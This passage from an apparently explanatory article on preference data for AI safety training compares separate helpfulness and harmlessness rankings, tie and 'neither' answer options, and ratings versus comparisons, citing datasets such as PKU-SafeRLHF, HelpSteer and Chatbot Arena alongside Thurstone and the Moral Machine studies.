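Dai and colleagues report a larger change in how often their own team approved the crowdworkers' answers. The team inspected 10% of the data and, on average, approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but less than 80% of the overall preferences. However, their rule was to accept a batch of annotations only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample, which would guarantee the first figure if it describes accepted batches. The lower figure still indicates that workers had trouble reproducing the researchers' overall preferences, perhaps because the researchers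 had their own view of how much harm should count.

Separate rankings did not solve an early problem with agreement in BeaverTails. For the first two weeks, crowdworkers labelled safety and ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, all in a single pass. They and the researchers disagreed so often about what made an answer harmless that much of the ranking data was unusable. Disputes arose over whether an incorrect answer was harmful and how an assistant should discuss subjects such as gun control. Ji and colleagues then made safety labelling its own stage and divided harm into the 14 categories, and agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%. Because the rankings were already separate, this gain came from making the safety label easier to apply.

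### How helpful is a good plan for a crime?

Separate rankings require raters to judge how useful a response would be to someone with bad intentions. Under the BeaverTails guide, raters set aside law and morality when judging helpfulness, so they should rank the more detailed and workable of two criminal plans as more helpful. Dai and colleagues learned from early consultations with their annotators that crowdworkers might struggle with such "artificially decoupled" qualities, so they wrote guides with examples to explain the distinction.

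Ji and colleagues gave more detail in the guidelines for PKU-SafeRLHF. In one example, a user asks how to steal corporate secrets and receives two similar sets of instructions. Under the guidelines, the shorter set is better because it gives the same information in fewer words, even though both sets explain how to commit a crime.

The two guides also differ on accuracy. BeaverTails tells annotators to ignore correctness when they rank helpfulness, but PKU-SafeRLHF makes accuracy the highest priority. When a request is dangerous, accuracy makes a response both more helpful and more harmful, since a bomb recipe that doesn't work is less useful to the user and less dangerous to others. Most annotators can't tell whether such a recipe would work. The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines treat questions that need expert knowledge of coding, finance, computer science or physics as impossible to mark, which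 could remove some of the prompts where a correct answer would do the most damage.

Even with a guide, harm may influence the helpfulness ranking. In another published example from PKU-SafeRLHF, a company facing a government lawsuit wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response explains how to do it through an intermediary. The other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests hiring a lawyer to settle the case. The annotations record the second response as both less harmful and more helpful. Under the BeaverTails rule, the bribery instructions should rank higher on helpfulness. Perhaps the annotator thought a lawyer would serve the company's real aim better, or perhaps disapproval of bribery affected the judgment. The example doesn't show which, and the two explanations would have different consequences for a reward model.

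Usefulness can also enter the harmlessness ranking, in this case by design. Under the BeaverTails guide, a flat refusal counts as safe, but annotators are told to rank a response with advice, facts and legal or moral guidance as safer still. Response C would therefore rank above "I can't help with that". This is good for training, because the assistant learns to refuse constructively, but it means the harmlessness ranking doesn't measure harm alone.

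A ranking based only on helpfulness favors competent advice on committing crimes. This is probably why training on helpfulness comparisons alone made the assistant less safe in the SafeDPO experiments.

### Do separate judgments produce a better assistant?

PKU-SafeRLHF contains both overall preferences and separate rankings of helpfulness and harmlessness for the same pairs of responses. Ji and colleagues used them to train three models built on successive generations of Meta's Llama. The table shows how often each model beat its own version from before this training.

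| Model | Helpfulness, one preference | Helpfulness, separate rankings | Harmlessness, one preference | Harmlessness, separate rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate rankings did better in every comparison, although the difference in harmlessness for Alpaca1 was only 0.4 percentage points. These win rates also come from comparisons, so a 94% win rate doesn't mean that 94% of the responses were safe.

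The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rating format. Ji and colleagues used ordinary RLHF to train on the overall preferences and Safe RLHF to train on the separate rankings. Safe RLHF also uses safety labels, through the cost model, and adjusts the weight on harm during training. The separate rankings, the safety labels or the changing weight could each explain the improvement.

Dai and colleagues have evidence that the algorithm accounts for part of Safe RLHF's improvement. They kept the separate scores for helpfulness and harm but combined them using a fixed weighting, and tried seven weightings. Even the moderate ones gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF, although both used the same human judgments.

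An experiment with BeaverTails suggests that the way a developer scores harm matters as well. GPT-4 compared several trained assistants with Alpaca-7B, their starting point:

| Training | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rankings, Safe RLHF | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| One mixed preference, simpler RLHF | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| Safe RLHF's algorithm, with harm scored by 14 classifiers | 74.00% | 64.50% |

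The first two rows have the same problem as the PKU-SafeRLHF results, because both the judgments and the algorithm differ. The last assistant was trained with the separate helpfulness ranking and the algorithm from Safe RLHF, but its harm score was the highest probability given by any harm-category classifier. It was less harmless than the assistant trained on a mixed preference. Judging harmlessness and helpfulness separately evidently doesn't help much if the harm score is poor.

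The choice of dataset can matter more than whether harmlessness and helpfulness are judged separately. When Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca2 with separate rankings, its harmlessness win rate was 94.0% using PKU-SafeRLHF and 63.8% using BeaverTails. All three models did worse on both harmlessness and helpfulness with separate rankings from BeaverTails than with overall preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF.

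PKU-SafeRLHF has both overall preferences and separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, so researchers could use it to run a cleaner test. They would train one reward model on the overall preferences and one on each separate ranking, combining the scores from the second pair with fixed weights. They would then train an assistant with each approach, using the same algorithm. If they left out the safety labels, only the format of the comparisons would differ.

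*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* comes closer to that test because it uses DPO for both the baseline and the alternative. The baseline merges the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings into one preference, which follows harmlessness unless both responses are safe. The alternative trains separate copies of a model to be more helpful, less helpful, more harmless and less harmless. It then subtracts the parameters of each "less" copy from those of the matching "more" copy and adds both differences to the original model's parameters.

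Across three base models, GPT-4o gave assistants trained on merged preferences average harmlessness scores of 6.3 to 6.5, and those trained on separate preferences 7.4 to 8.0. Helpfulness scores were also higher with separate preferences, but by at most half a point. On the unified cost model from Safe RLHF, the average score was on the unsafe side of zero for the merged-preference assistants and on the safe side for the others. Scores from Perspective API, an automated detector of toxic language, were almost the same for both groups.

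This still doesn't test what raters should be asked, because no rater gave an overall judgment. A rule produced the merged preference from separate human rankings. Adding the difference between two oppositely trained copies may also change a model more than ordinary DPO does, so the gain could come partly from stronger training.

Other researchers have kept the two rankings separate during training. *MidPO* (2025) trains one expert component on helpfulness comparisons and another on safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trains a single model with DPO on one quality and then the other, in both orders, to test whether the later training undoes the earlier. Harmlessness remained stable with PKU-SafeRLHF but partly degraded with Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons come from different prompts.

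The paper describes harmlessness as a much stronger signal in its PKU-SafeRLHF data, where many pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe response. Kumar and colleagues found that only 16% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs they examined had one safe and one unsafe response in the expected order. The stability may therefore depend on which pairs the researchers selected, and might not hold when both responses are unsafe.

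## What happens when raters may answer "neither", "tie" or "by how much"?

Instead of asking for a separate safety label, a developer can also add more answer options to the comparison. A rater can then call a tie if the two responses seem about equally harmful, answer "neither is acceptable" if they consider both unsafe, or give a preference strength to estimate how much less harmful one is than the other.

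These answers are easy to confuse. Response A, the rumour with invented crimes, has a harm score of +3, and response B, the insinuation, has +1. A careful rater would find neither response acceptable but would still call B clearly better, so the pair isn't a tie. Two polite replies with almost the same score would be a tie, and both would be acceptable.

Some interfaces offer a single answer for two good options and two bad ones. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave language models moral dilemmas and let them answer that both actions were "equally valid/invalid". The paper excluded these answers when ranking the models' values and separately reported how often the models avoided a choice.

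### What a tie reveals about the scores

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties, and statisticians have extended it in several ways. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain two of the best-known extensions. Rao and Kupper argued in 1967 that a judge's perception has a threshold, and that the judge will declare a tie when the difference they perceive falls below it. If $r$ is a response's reward (the harm score with its sign reversed) and $\alpha$ is the threshold, then

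$$P(\text{B better}) = \sigma(r_B - r_A - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{A better}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B - \alpha)$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With $\alpha$ at zero, ties disappear and the Bradley-Terry model returns. Chen, Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ at about 1.1, which makes two equally good responses tie half the time. For A and B, with rewards of −3 and −1, the model then predicts that 71% of raters will prefer B, 4% will prefer A and 25% will call a tie.

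Davidson's 1970 version makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. If equal responses again tie half the time, it predicts that 39% of raters will call A and B a tie. Among the raters who choose, it keeps the Bradley-Terry odds of about seven to one for B, whereas Rao and Kupper's threshold raises them to about 16 to one.

Like the Bradley-Terry model, both versions depend only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so no number of ties can establish the reward level that separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

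The same limit applies when a developer trains an assistant on ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues built both tie models into DPO, which trains an assistant directly on pairs. Training on a tied pair then brings the implied rewards of its two responses closer together. Ideally, the assistant keeps writing the two in the same proportion as before training, but it can do so whether it writes them rarely or most of the time.

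Their experiments were on translation and summarisation, not harm. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better text marked as the winner, made the results worse. The versions of DPO that model ties could use the same pairs without making the results worse, and the trained models stayed closer to their starting point. The ties were not declared by raters. For translation, the researchers took the two versions of a sentence with the closest automatic quality scores. For summaries, they used a DPO-trained model to find the closest pairs. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from a Bradley-Terry model with ties, and leaves human-labelled datasets with ties to future work.

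### Giving "neither" a score of its own

Economists who study choices among products often include an *outside option*, which is to buy none of them. Rho and Lee adapted this idea for the reward model described earlier, whose simulated rater could reject every candidate. Rejection competes with the responses as if it were one more item, and its reward is fixed at zero. For two responses, the probabilities are

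$$P(\text{B}) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{1 + e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}, \qquad P(\text{neither}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

The 1 in the denominator is $e^0$, the contribution of the outside option. The table compares this model with Rao and Kupper's, first for the original rewards and then with 5 added to both rewards.

| Predicted answer | A at −3, B at −1 | A at +2, B at +4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tie model:** B better | 71.1% | 71.1% |
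| **Tie model:** A better | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| **Tie model:** tie | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| **Outside option:** B | 25.9% | 86.7% |
| **Outside option:** A | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| **Outside option:** neither | 70.5% | 1.6% |

The tie model predicts the same answers in both columns. With an outside option, the share of "neither" falls from 70.5% to 1.6%, so a developer who observes that share can tell the two sets of rewards apart. The rewards are now measured from a fixed point, and raters would accept a response with a reward of zero half the time if they saw it alone.

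The model produces this result because it assumes that a rater's random variation in judging one response is independent of their variation in judging another, so each extra candidate adds another chance that the rater will accept something. It predicts that 73% of raters would reject B if they saw it alone, but only 58% would reject both responses if they saw B next to an equally harmful second insinuation. The assumption fits both-unsafe pairs badly, because real raters who object to smearing a colleague would presumably reject the second smear for the same reason as the first.

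Some evidence suggests that similar responses do compete mainly with each other. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) had language models choose from menus of three answers. Pooled over prompts, a near-copy of an answer took votes mostly from that answer, although the effect was weaker within a single prompt. A developer who fits the simple formula to pairs of near-identical responses could therefore put the zero point in the wrong place.

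An answer of "neither" also doesn't show which response is worse. In the first column, the order of A and B comes entirely from the 29% of raters who accepted one of the smears. If every rater applied the safety line firmly, all of them would answer "neither", and the data would not distinguish an insinuation from invented crimes. When a rater instead chooses C, the constructive reply, over B, the choice implies that C is acceptable but doesn't show whether B is.

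### "Both are bad" in Chatbot Arena

The largest public record of such answers comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and compare the replies. It has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes about 1.8 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors chose "tie" in 18.7% of them and "both are bad" in 17.0%. They were judging quality in general, so a "both are bad" vote may mean that both models got a sum wrong, not that both replies were harmful.

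Ratings usually lose the distinction between "both are bad" and an ordinary tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes how earlier work on the Arena treated a tie as halfway between a win and a loss. In their own ratings, Chen, Zheng and Zhu give each model half a win for both kinds of vote, which pulls the two models' scores together. Applied to A and B, the same rule would train a reward model to score an insinuation and a set of invented crimes as equally harmful, because a rater had found both unacceptable.

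Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned whether a draw shows that two models are equally good. They replayed about 160,000 votes from three Arena datasets in order, predicting each result from the ratings so far. Four rating systems predicted results, including draws, better when they didn't update the ratings after draws, with average relative gains of 0.5% to 3.0%. Omitting the same number of votes at random brought no gain, so the improvement didn't come from using fewer votes.

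They attribute draws more to the question than to the models. GPT-4.1 graded 3,000 of the questions for difficulty, and draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions than on the rest. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference to the likelihood of a draw.

Tang and colleagues don't separate ordinary ties from "both are bad" votes. Draws make up 30% to 40% of their data, about the same as ties and "both are bad" votes combined in the larger log, so they probably include both. That could hide an effect of question difficulty. Two models will often both succeed on an easy question and both fail on a hard one, and if both outcomes count as draws, these tendencies partly cancel out. In the larger log, "both are bad" made up 14.7% of votes on easy English questions and 17.2% on English questions overall, which fits this explanation.

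The merging does little harm to a leaderboard. Bakshi and colleagues corrected the Arena's Bradley-Terry scores for several problems. Their version predicted new votes better, mostly because it modelled ties, but the models' ranking barely changed. The lost information matters to a developer who wants to know whether the winning answer was good enough.

### A zero point that moves

Even when an interface keeps "neither" as a separate option, raters' standard for choosing it can change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu looked at pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed, such as dated releases of GPT-4. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The models kept their order, and in 2024 neither the stronger model's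 share of the votes that picked a winner nor the share of ties showed a trend.

In the outside-option model, a rise in "neither" votes from 15.5% to 23.3% is equivalent to lowering every reward by about 0.5, if every other vote counts as accepting at least one answer. A response that scored +0.3 by the earlier standard would score −0.2 by the later one, so the same text would go from acceptable to unacceptable.

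The monthly rise was still 1.57 points after the researchers controlled for the questions' language, length and several signs of difficulty, so harder questions probably don't fully explain it. The public log records these features but not the questions themselves. The rise also appeared when the researchers compared votes from the same network address over time. They can't tell whether voters raised their standards or got better at spotting flaws, and the votes don't show whether people's standards for harm changed in the same way.

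Because the drift was similar across models, the researchers could largely remove it. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer who collects acceptability judgments over several years could do the same by mixing a fixed set of old responses into each new batch.

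### Strength and "neither" at NVIDIA

NVIDIA's public preference datasets let annotators rate how strongly they prefer a response or reject both. In the first, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators compared each pair of responses. They could call either response slightly better, better or much better, or answer "Neither response is valid". They could not choose a tie, because the researchers wanted to discourage "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look closely at small differences.

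Annotators couldn't choose "tie", but some pairs still ended in one. The researchers averaged the three most similar answers for each pair and rounded the result, and 22% of pairs came out at zero because annotators had leaned in opposite directions. The researchers excluded these pairs from training. But forcing a choice also revealed differences that ratings had missed. The same annotators had first rated each response on a five-point scale, and in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, they still consistently preferred one response.

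The strengths behaved like distances. When annotators called a response much better, the two helpfulness ratings were three or four points apart in 93.4% of cases. To use this in training, the researchers multiplied the ranking loss by the strength, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

$$-m \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

This makes a "better" pair count as if it appeared twice in the data, whereas the margin in Llama 2 requires a wider gap between the scores. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks two responses correctly, a model trained this way scored 92.7, compared with 91.5 with either the ordinary loss or the margin. Starting from a model already trained on the single-response helpfulness ratings raised the score to 93.7. RewardBench tests only the order of the responses, so these results would not reveal a misplaced zero point.

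The "neither" option could in principle have identified unacceptable pairs, but NVIDIA used it to discard data. The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), excludes any pair for which even one annotator chose "neither". Suppose one annotator in five would choose it for a certain pair. With three annotators, the pair has a 49% chance of removal, and with five, 67%. This keeps poor material out of training, but a reward model can't learn what an unacceptable pair looks like from the more than 40,000 pairs that remain.

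"Invalid" also does not mean "unsafe". Annotators on the earlier dataset were told to use the option when both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. If both responses were unacceptable but one was plainly milder, a conscientious annotator could record the milder one as better, leaving no sign that it was unacceptable. This would seldom have happened in HelpSteer3, because the team filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses before annotation.

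### Whom should a car spare?

Moral psychologists have argued over the same design choice. In the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Each visitor made 13 choices between two outcomes that differed in up to nine respects, including the number of victims and their age, sex and social status. The researchers used millions of these choices to estimate how much each respect counted. The results suggested that people wanted cars to favour the young over the old, women over men and people of high status over people of low status.

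Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the format had produced some of these preferences. They surveyed samples meant to resemble the populations of Britain and the United States, asking about one characteristic at a time, and analysed the answers of the 2,352 people who passed their attention checks. About half of them, chosen at random, had to say which group a car should kill to save the other. The rest could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

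Of those who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women, but of those offered equal treatment as an option, 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions, all except whether to save more people or fewer.

A forced choice between two groups records only which one each person favors, so the 87.7% doesn't measure how strong the preference is. Nearly everyone may lean the same way, but so slightly that they would rather not have a car act on it. Bigman and Gray illustrate this with a thought experiment. If the Moral Machine had asked people to choose between black and white victims, the totals might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody could conclude from them that the public wants racist cars.

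Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argued in a published reply that the new option had an unfair advantage because the other two mentioned killing and "treat equally" didn't. They said an equally accurate wording would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the new option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues noted that for half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study.

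They also had their own unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set for each characteristic after the 13 choices, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Each slider started at the website's estimate of that visitor's preference, and 585,531 people moved at least one. The most common setting was equality for sex, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and action against inaction, all of which had counted for little in the original results. It was not equality for age, the number of lives, obeying the law, or humans against animals, which had counted for a lot. The two methods conflicted only on social status, where people had favoured those of high status in their choices but equality on the sliders.

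The two teams agree about sex and status but still disagree about age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment. The sliders' starting positions may have kept some visitors close to their earlier choices, and the wording of the third option may have drawn other people towards equality. Still, the slider results suggest that forced choices distort some preferences more than others. Preferences that weigh heavily against other considerations mostly remain when the format changes, but weak ones can disappear.

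"Treat equally" is not quite a tie, because some people may have chosen it because they value the two groups the same, and others because they object to any rule that sorts victims by sex. The second group is rejecting both of the other rules, much like a rater who rejects two smears. But Bigman and Gray gave them an acceptable rule to choose instead, while a "neither" button alone doesn't offer the rater an acceptable response.

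### What "neither" costs

Raters can answer "neither" or "tie" simply because the choice is difficult. A rater who faces two long and unpleasant responses can press "neither" after reading the first few lines, and the record will look the same as if they had considered both responses carefully and rejected them.

The Arena votes give some reason to think that people don't use the "both are bad" button mainly to avoid close calls. If visitors had increasingly used it that way, the votes that picked a winner would have come from easier comparisons, and the stronger model should have won more of them. The stronger model's share of wins stayed flat in 2024. But Arena visitors choose to take part and write their own questions, and a paid rater working through hundreds of harmful responses has more reason to skip a hard comparison.

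Market researchers have a similar problem when a survey lets shoppers turn down every product. This *no-choice option* makes the survey more like a real shop, where people can leave with nothing, but shoppers may pick it because the products are poor or because deciding between them is hard. A *dual-response* question separates these reasons by having shoppers first choose a product and then say whether they would buy it.

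Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend much the same for comparing AI models, with a forced choice and a separate judgment of acceptability for each comparison. For A and B, the rater would choose B as less harmful and then judge it unacceptable. A rater who rejects the less harmful response should also reject the other, so these two answers imply that both are unacceptable. For B and C, the rater would choose C and judge it acceptable, but the developer would still have to ask whether B is acceptable.

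## Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

Researchers often prefer comparisons because people make them faster and more consistently than ratings. A rating scores one item on its own, for example from 1 to 7, and a safety label is a rating with only two possible answers. Comparisons usually give a more reliable order, although few of the experiments concern harm. Even a perfectly reliable order doesn't show which items are safe.

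### Thurstone's scale of crimes

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone measured how serious people thought 19 offences were, from vagrancy to homicide. He paired every offence with every other, which made 171 pairs, and asked 266 students at the University of Chicago to underline the more serious offence in each. The students had to choose one even if the two seemed "equally serious, or equally inoffensive".

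Thurstone proposed that the size of a majority indicates how far apart two items are. If 90% of students call murder worse than smuggling, and 55% call smuggling worse than bootlegging, then murder must be much further from smuggling than smuggling is from bootlegging.

To turn majorities into numbers, he assumed that each offence has an average seriousness, but that it seems a little more or less serious from one judgment to the next, following a bell curve. His *law of comparative judgment* is

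$$S_k - S_a = x_{ka}\sqrt{\sigma_k^2 + \sigma_a^2}$$

Here $S_k$ and $S_a$ are the average seriousness of two offences, and $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_a$ measure how much the judgments of each vary. A table of the bell curve converts the share of students who called $k$ worse into $x_{ka}$. A 90% majority gives 1.28 and a 55% majority gives 0.13, so if judgments of all offences vary equally, the first pair of offences is about ten times as far apart as the second. The Bradley-Terry model works the same way but uses a logistic curve.

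The scale predicted the students' answers fairly well. Seduction, then on the list of offences, scored 2.273 and forgery 1.562, with variations of 0.438 and 0.613. The formula predicted that 83% of students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. Most of the other predictions Thurstone discusses were close, but some were off by 8 or 9 percentage points.

Thurstone's scale doesn't show which offences the students found unacceptable. He put zero at vagrancy, the offence they judged least serious, to avoid negative scores. If he had included a milder offence, zero would have moved there. A student who wanted bootleggers in prison and one who saw nothing wrong with bootlegging could have given identical answers to all 171 questions.

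Distances also depend on how much people disagree. If everyone calls murder worse than possessing cannabis, the formula makes the distance infinite. Trynes (1993) had 78 New Zealand students and army personnel compare ten crimes, and all or nearly all of them agreed on so many pairs that she had to use a version of the method designed for incomplete data.

### How ratings go wrong

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) describes several weaknesses of ratings. Two people who feel the same about an item may rate it differently, and the same person may rate it differently on different days. People may favour one part of the scale, such as the middle. They can also find a scale too restrictive if it has few points, or overwhelming if it has many.

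In one study, crowdworkers rated how positive or negative words and short phrases were, from −4 to +4. They rated 180 of them twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. In 37% of cases, a worker gave a different rating the second time, and the average change was 1.27 points. Longer gaps led to more changes.

Raters of harmful text can also become desensitised, which threatens safety labels more than comparisons. *Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) warns that someone who has just read several highly offensive comments may no longer find a moderately offensive one offensive. Similarly, a rater who has read a dozen vicious rumours like response A might label the insinuation in response B safe, but could still see that B is less harmful than A.

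Comparisons aren't perfectly stable either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of cases. This rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. These results aren't directly comparable with the 37% for ratings, because switching to the other response is a bigger change than moving one point on a nine-point scale.

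### When does comparing beat scoring?

In principle, ratings contain more information than comparisons, because researchers can work out the order of two responses from their ratings but can't recover the ratings from the order. This doesn't necessarily mean that ratings order responses as well as comparisons do.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, found that comparisons usually had fewer errors than ratings. In each of seven experiments with 100 crowdworkers, some workers gave a number for each item, and others saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the higher number. The researchers converted the ratings into an order and counted errors. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so for those the table shows how often workers disagreed with each other.

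| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
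| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing items produced fewer errors than scoring them in every task. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two items by scoring each one and checking which score is higher. If they did, asking for scores would produce no more errors than asking for comparisons.

Comparisons had an advantage of only 2 points for taglines and 5 for search results, the two tasks that depend on opinion. Judging harm is probably more like these tasks than like estimating the distance between two cities. Comparing was also faster, but workers who saw items in pairs presumably gave about half as many answers.

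Fewer errors per answer don't settle the matter, because a comparison provides only one of two answers, while a rating can take many values. Shah and colleagues therefore asked which format estimates a set of scores more accurately from the same number of judgments. With $n$ ratings spread evenly over $d$ items, the average squared error per item is

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the noise in a rating. This is the usual formula for the error of an average, since each item receives $n/d$ ratings. For comparisons with noise $\sigma_o$, they prove that the worst-case error under the best method of estimation lies between

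$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

The number $\kappa$ is never more than 1/4, and it shrinks as the spread of the true scores grows relative to the noise.

The errors for comparisons and ratings both fall in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of judgments, so collecting more judgments doesn't change which format is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) also concludes that the choice depends on the noise in each format and the range of the scores, not on the number of items or judgments.

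However, the theorem leaves most practical cases open. Since $\kappa$ is at most 1/4, it can guarantee better results from comparisons only when $\sigma_c^2$ is more than 80 times $\sigma_o^2$, and from ratings only when $\sigma_o^2$ is more than 5,000 times $\sigma_c^2$. The upper limit for comparisons also grows when $\kappa$ is very small. Trynes had this problem because when items are so far apart that everyone agrees on their order, comparisons reveal little about the distances between them.

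Shah and colleagues advise researchers to first measure the noise in both formats by trying them on a few items with known answers. This is hard for harm, because nobody has a list of responses whose true harmfulness is known. The theorem also assumes that the scores sum to zero in the comparison format, so it can't be used to judge how well either format separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

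### Best-worst scaling

Comparing every pair takes a lot of work, since a hundred items form 4,950 pairs. *Best-worst scaling* reduces the work by showing people several items at once, usually four, and asking which has the most of some quality and which has the least. With four items, these two answers settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. An item's score is the percentage of times people chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst.

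Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with their nine-point rating scale on the same 3,207 words and phrases, using the same number of annotations for both methods. To measure reliability, they repeatedly split the annotations into random halves, ranked the terms using each half and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings.

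The gap was far wider for difficult phrases. For 83 positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. AI responses are much longer and more complicated than these phrases, so best-worst scaling might have a large benefit for them too, but this experiment didn't test that.

Best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many annotations to match the ratings' reliability of 0.95. But each best-worst annotation involved reading four terms and making two choices, rather than reading and rating a single term. Quirk's, a market research magazine, reports that best-worst surveys can take about three times as long as rating scales. If each annotation also took three times as long, best-worst scaling would save only about 10% of the annotators' time.

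Hada and colleagues used best-worst scaling on 6,000 Reddit comments. Six crowdworkers chose the most and least offensive comment in each set of four, which gave about 48 judgments per comment. Scores ran from −1 (most supportive) to +1 (most offensive), and scores from two halves of the judgments had a correlation of 0.88. This shows that people can rank offensive text reliably, but the study can't show whether ranking works better than rating because it collected no ratings of the same comments.

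Zero on this scale is only the score of an average comment, because every answer adds one "most" and one "least". The researchers deliberately included more negative and emotional comments than a random sample would contain. If they had chosen nastier comments, a mildly rude one would have scored lower. They leave users of the data to set their own thresholds.

### When the two formats disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover tested both formats in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023). They used Alpaca-7B to write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. People and GPT-3.5 rated single responses from 1 to 7 for overall quality, including accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Separately, they compared pairs of responses, with the option of calling the two equal. The researchers then checked whether the ratings and the comparison for each pair favoured the same response.

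| Result for a pair | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and comparison agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Ratings equal, comparison picks a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Comparison equal, ratings pick a winner | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Ratings and comparison pick opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasise that ratings and comparisons disagree for about 60% of pairs. Most of these disagreements are ties in one format but not the other, and outright reversals are much rarer. Even so, the agreement is weak. If people's ratings and comparisons had been unrelated but had produced the same totals, they would still have agreed on 33% of pairs, or 38% for GPT-3.5.

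But the human disagreement may have little to do with the format. When the researchers checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point if only one side called a pair equal. With the same scoring, agreement between people's ratings and their comparisons was 63.1%. Switching formats therefore seems to cause about as much disagreement as switching people, though the two figures come from different calculations, so this isn't a controlled test.

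A second experiment gives better evidence that the format matters. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to choose the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. People judged the chosen responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Training on comparisons had a large advantage only when people also judged by comparison. In that case, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings.

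*TrustJudge* (2025) reports similar conflicts with AI judges, where a response with a lower score can beat one with a higher score in a direct comparison. AI judges' comparisons can also form a loop that no set of scores can fit, in which one response beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

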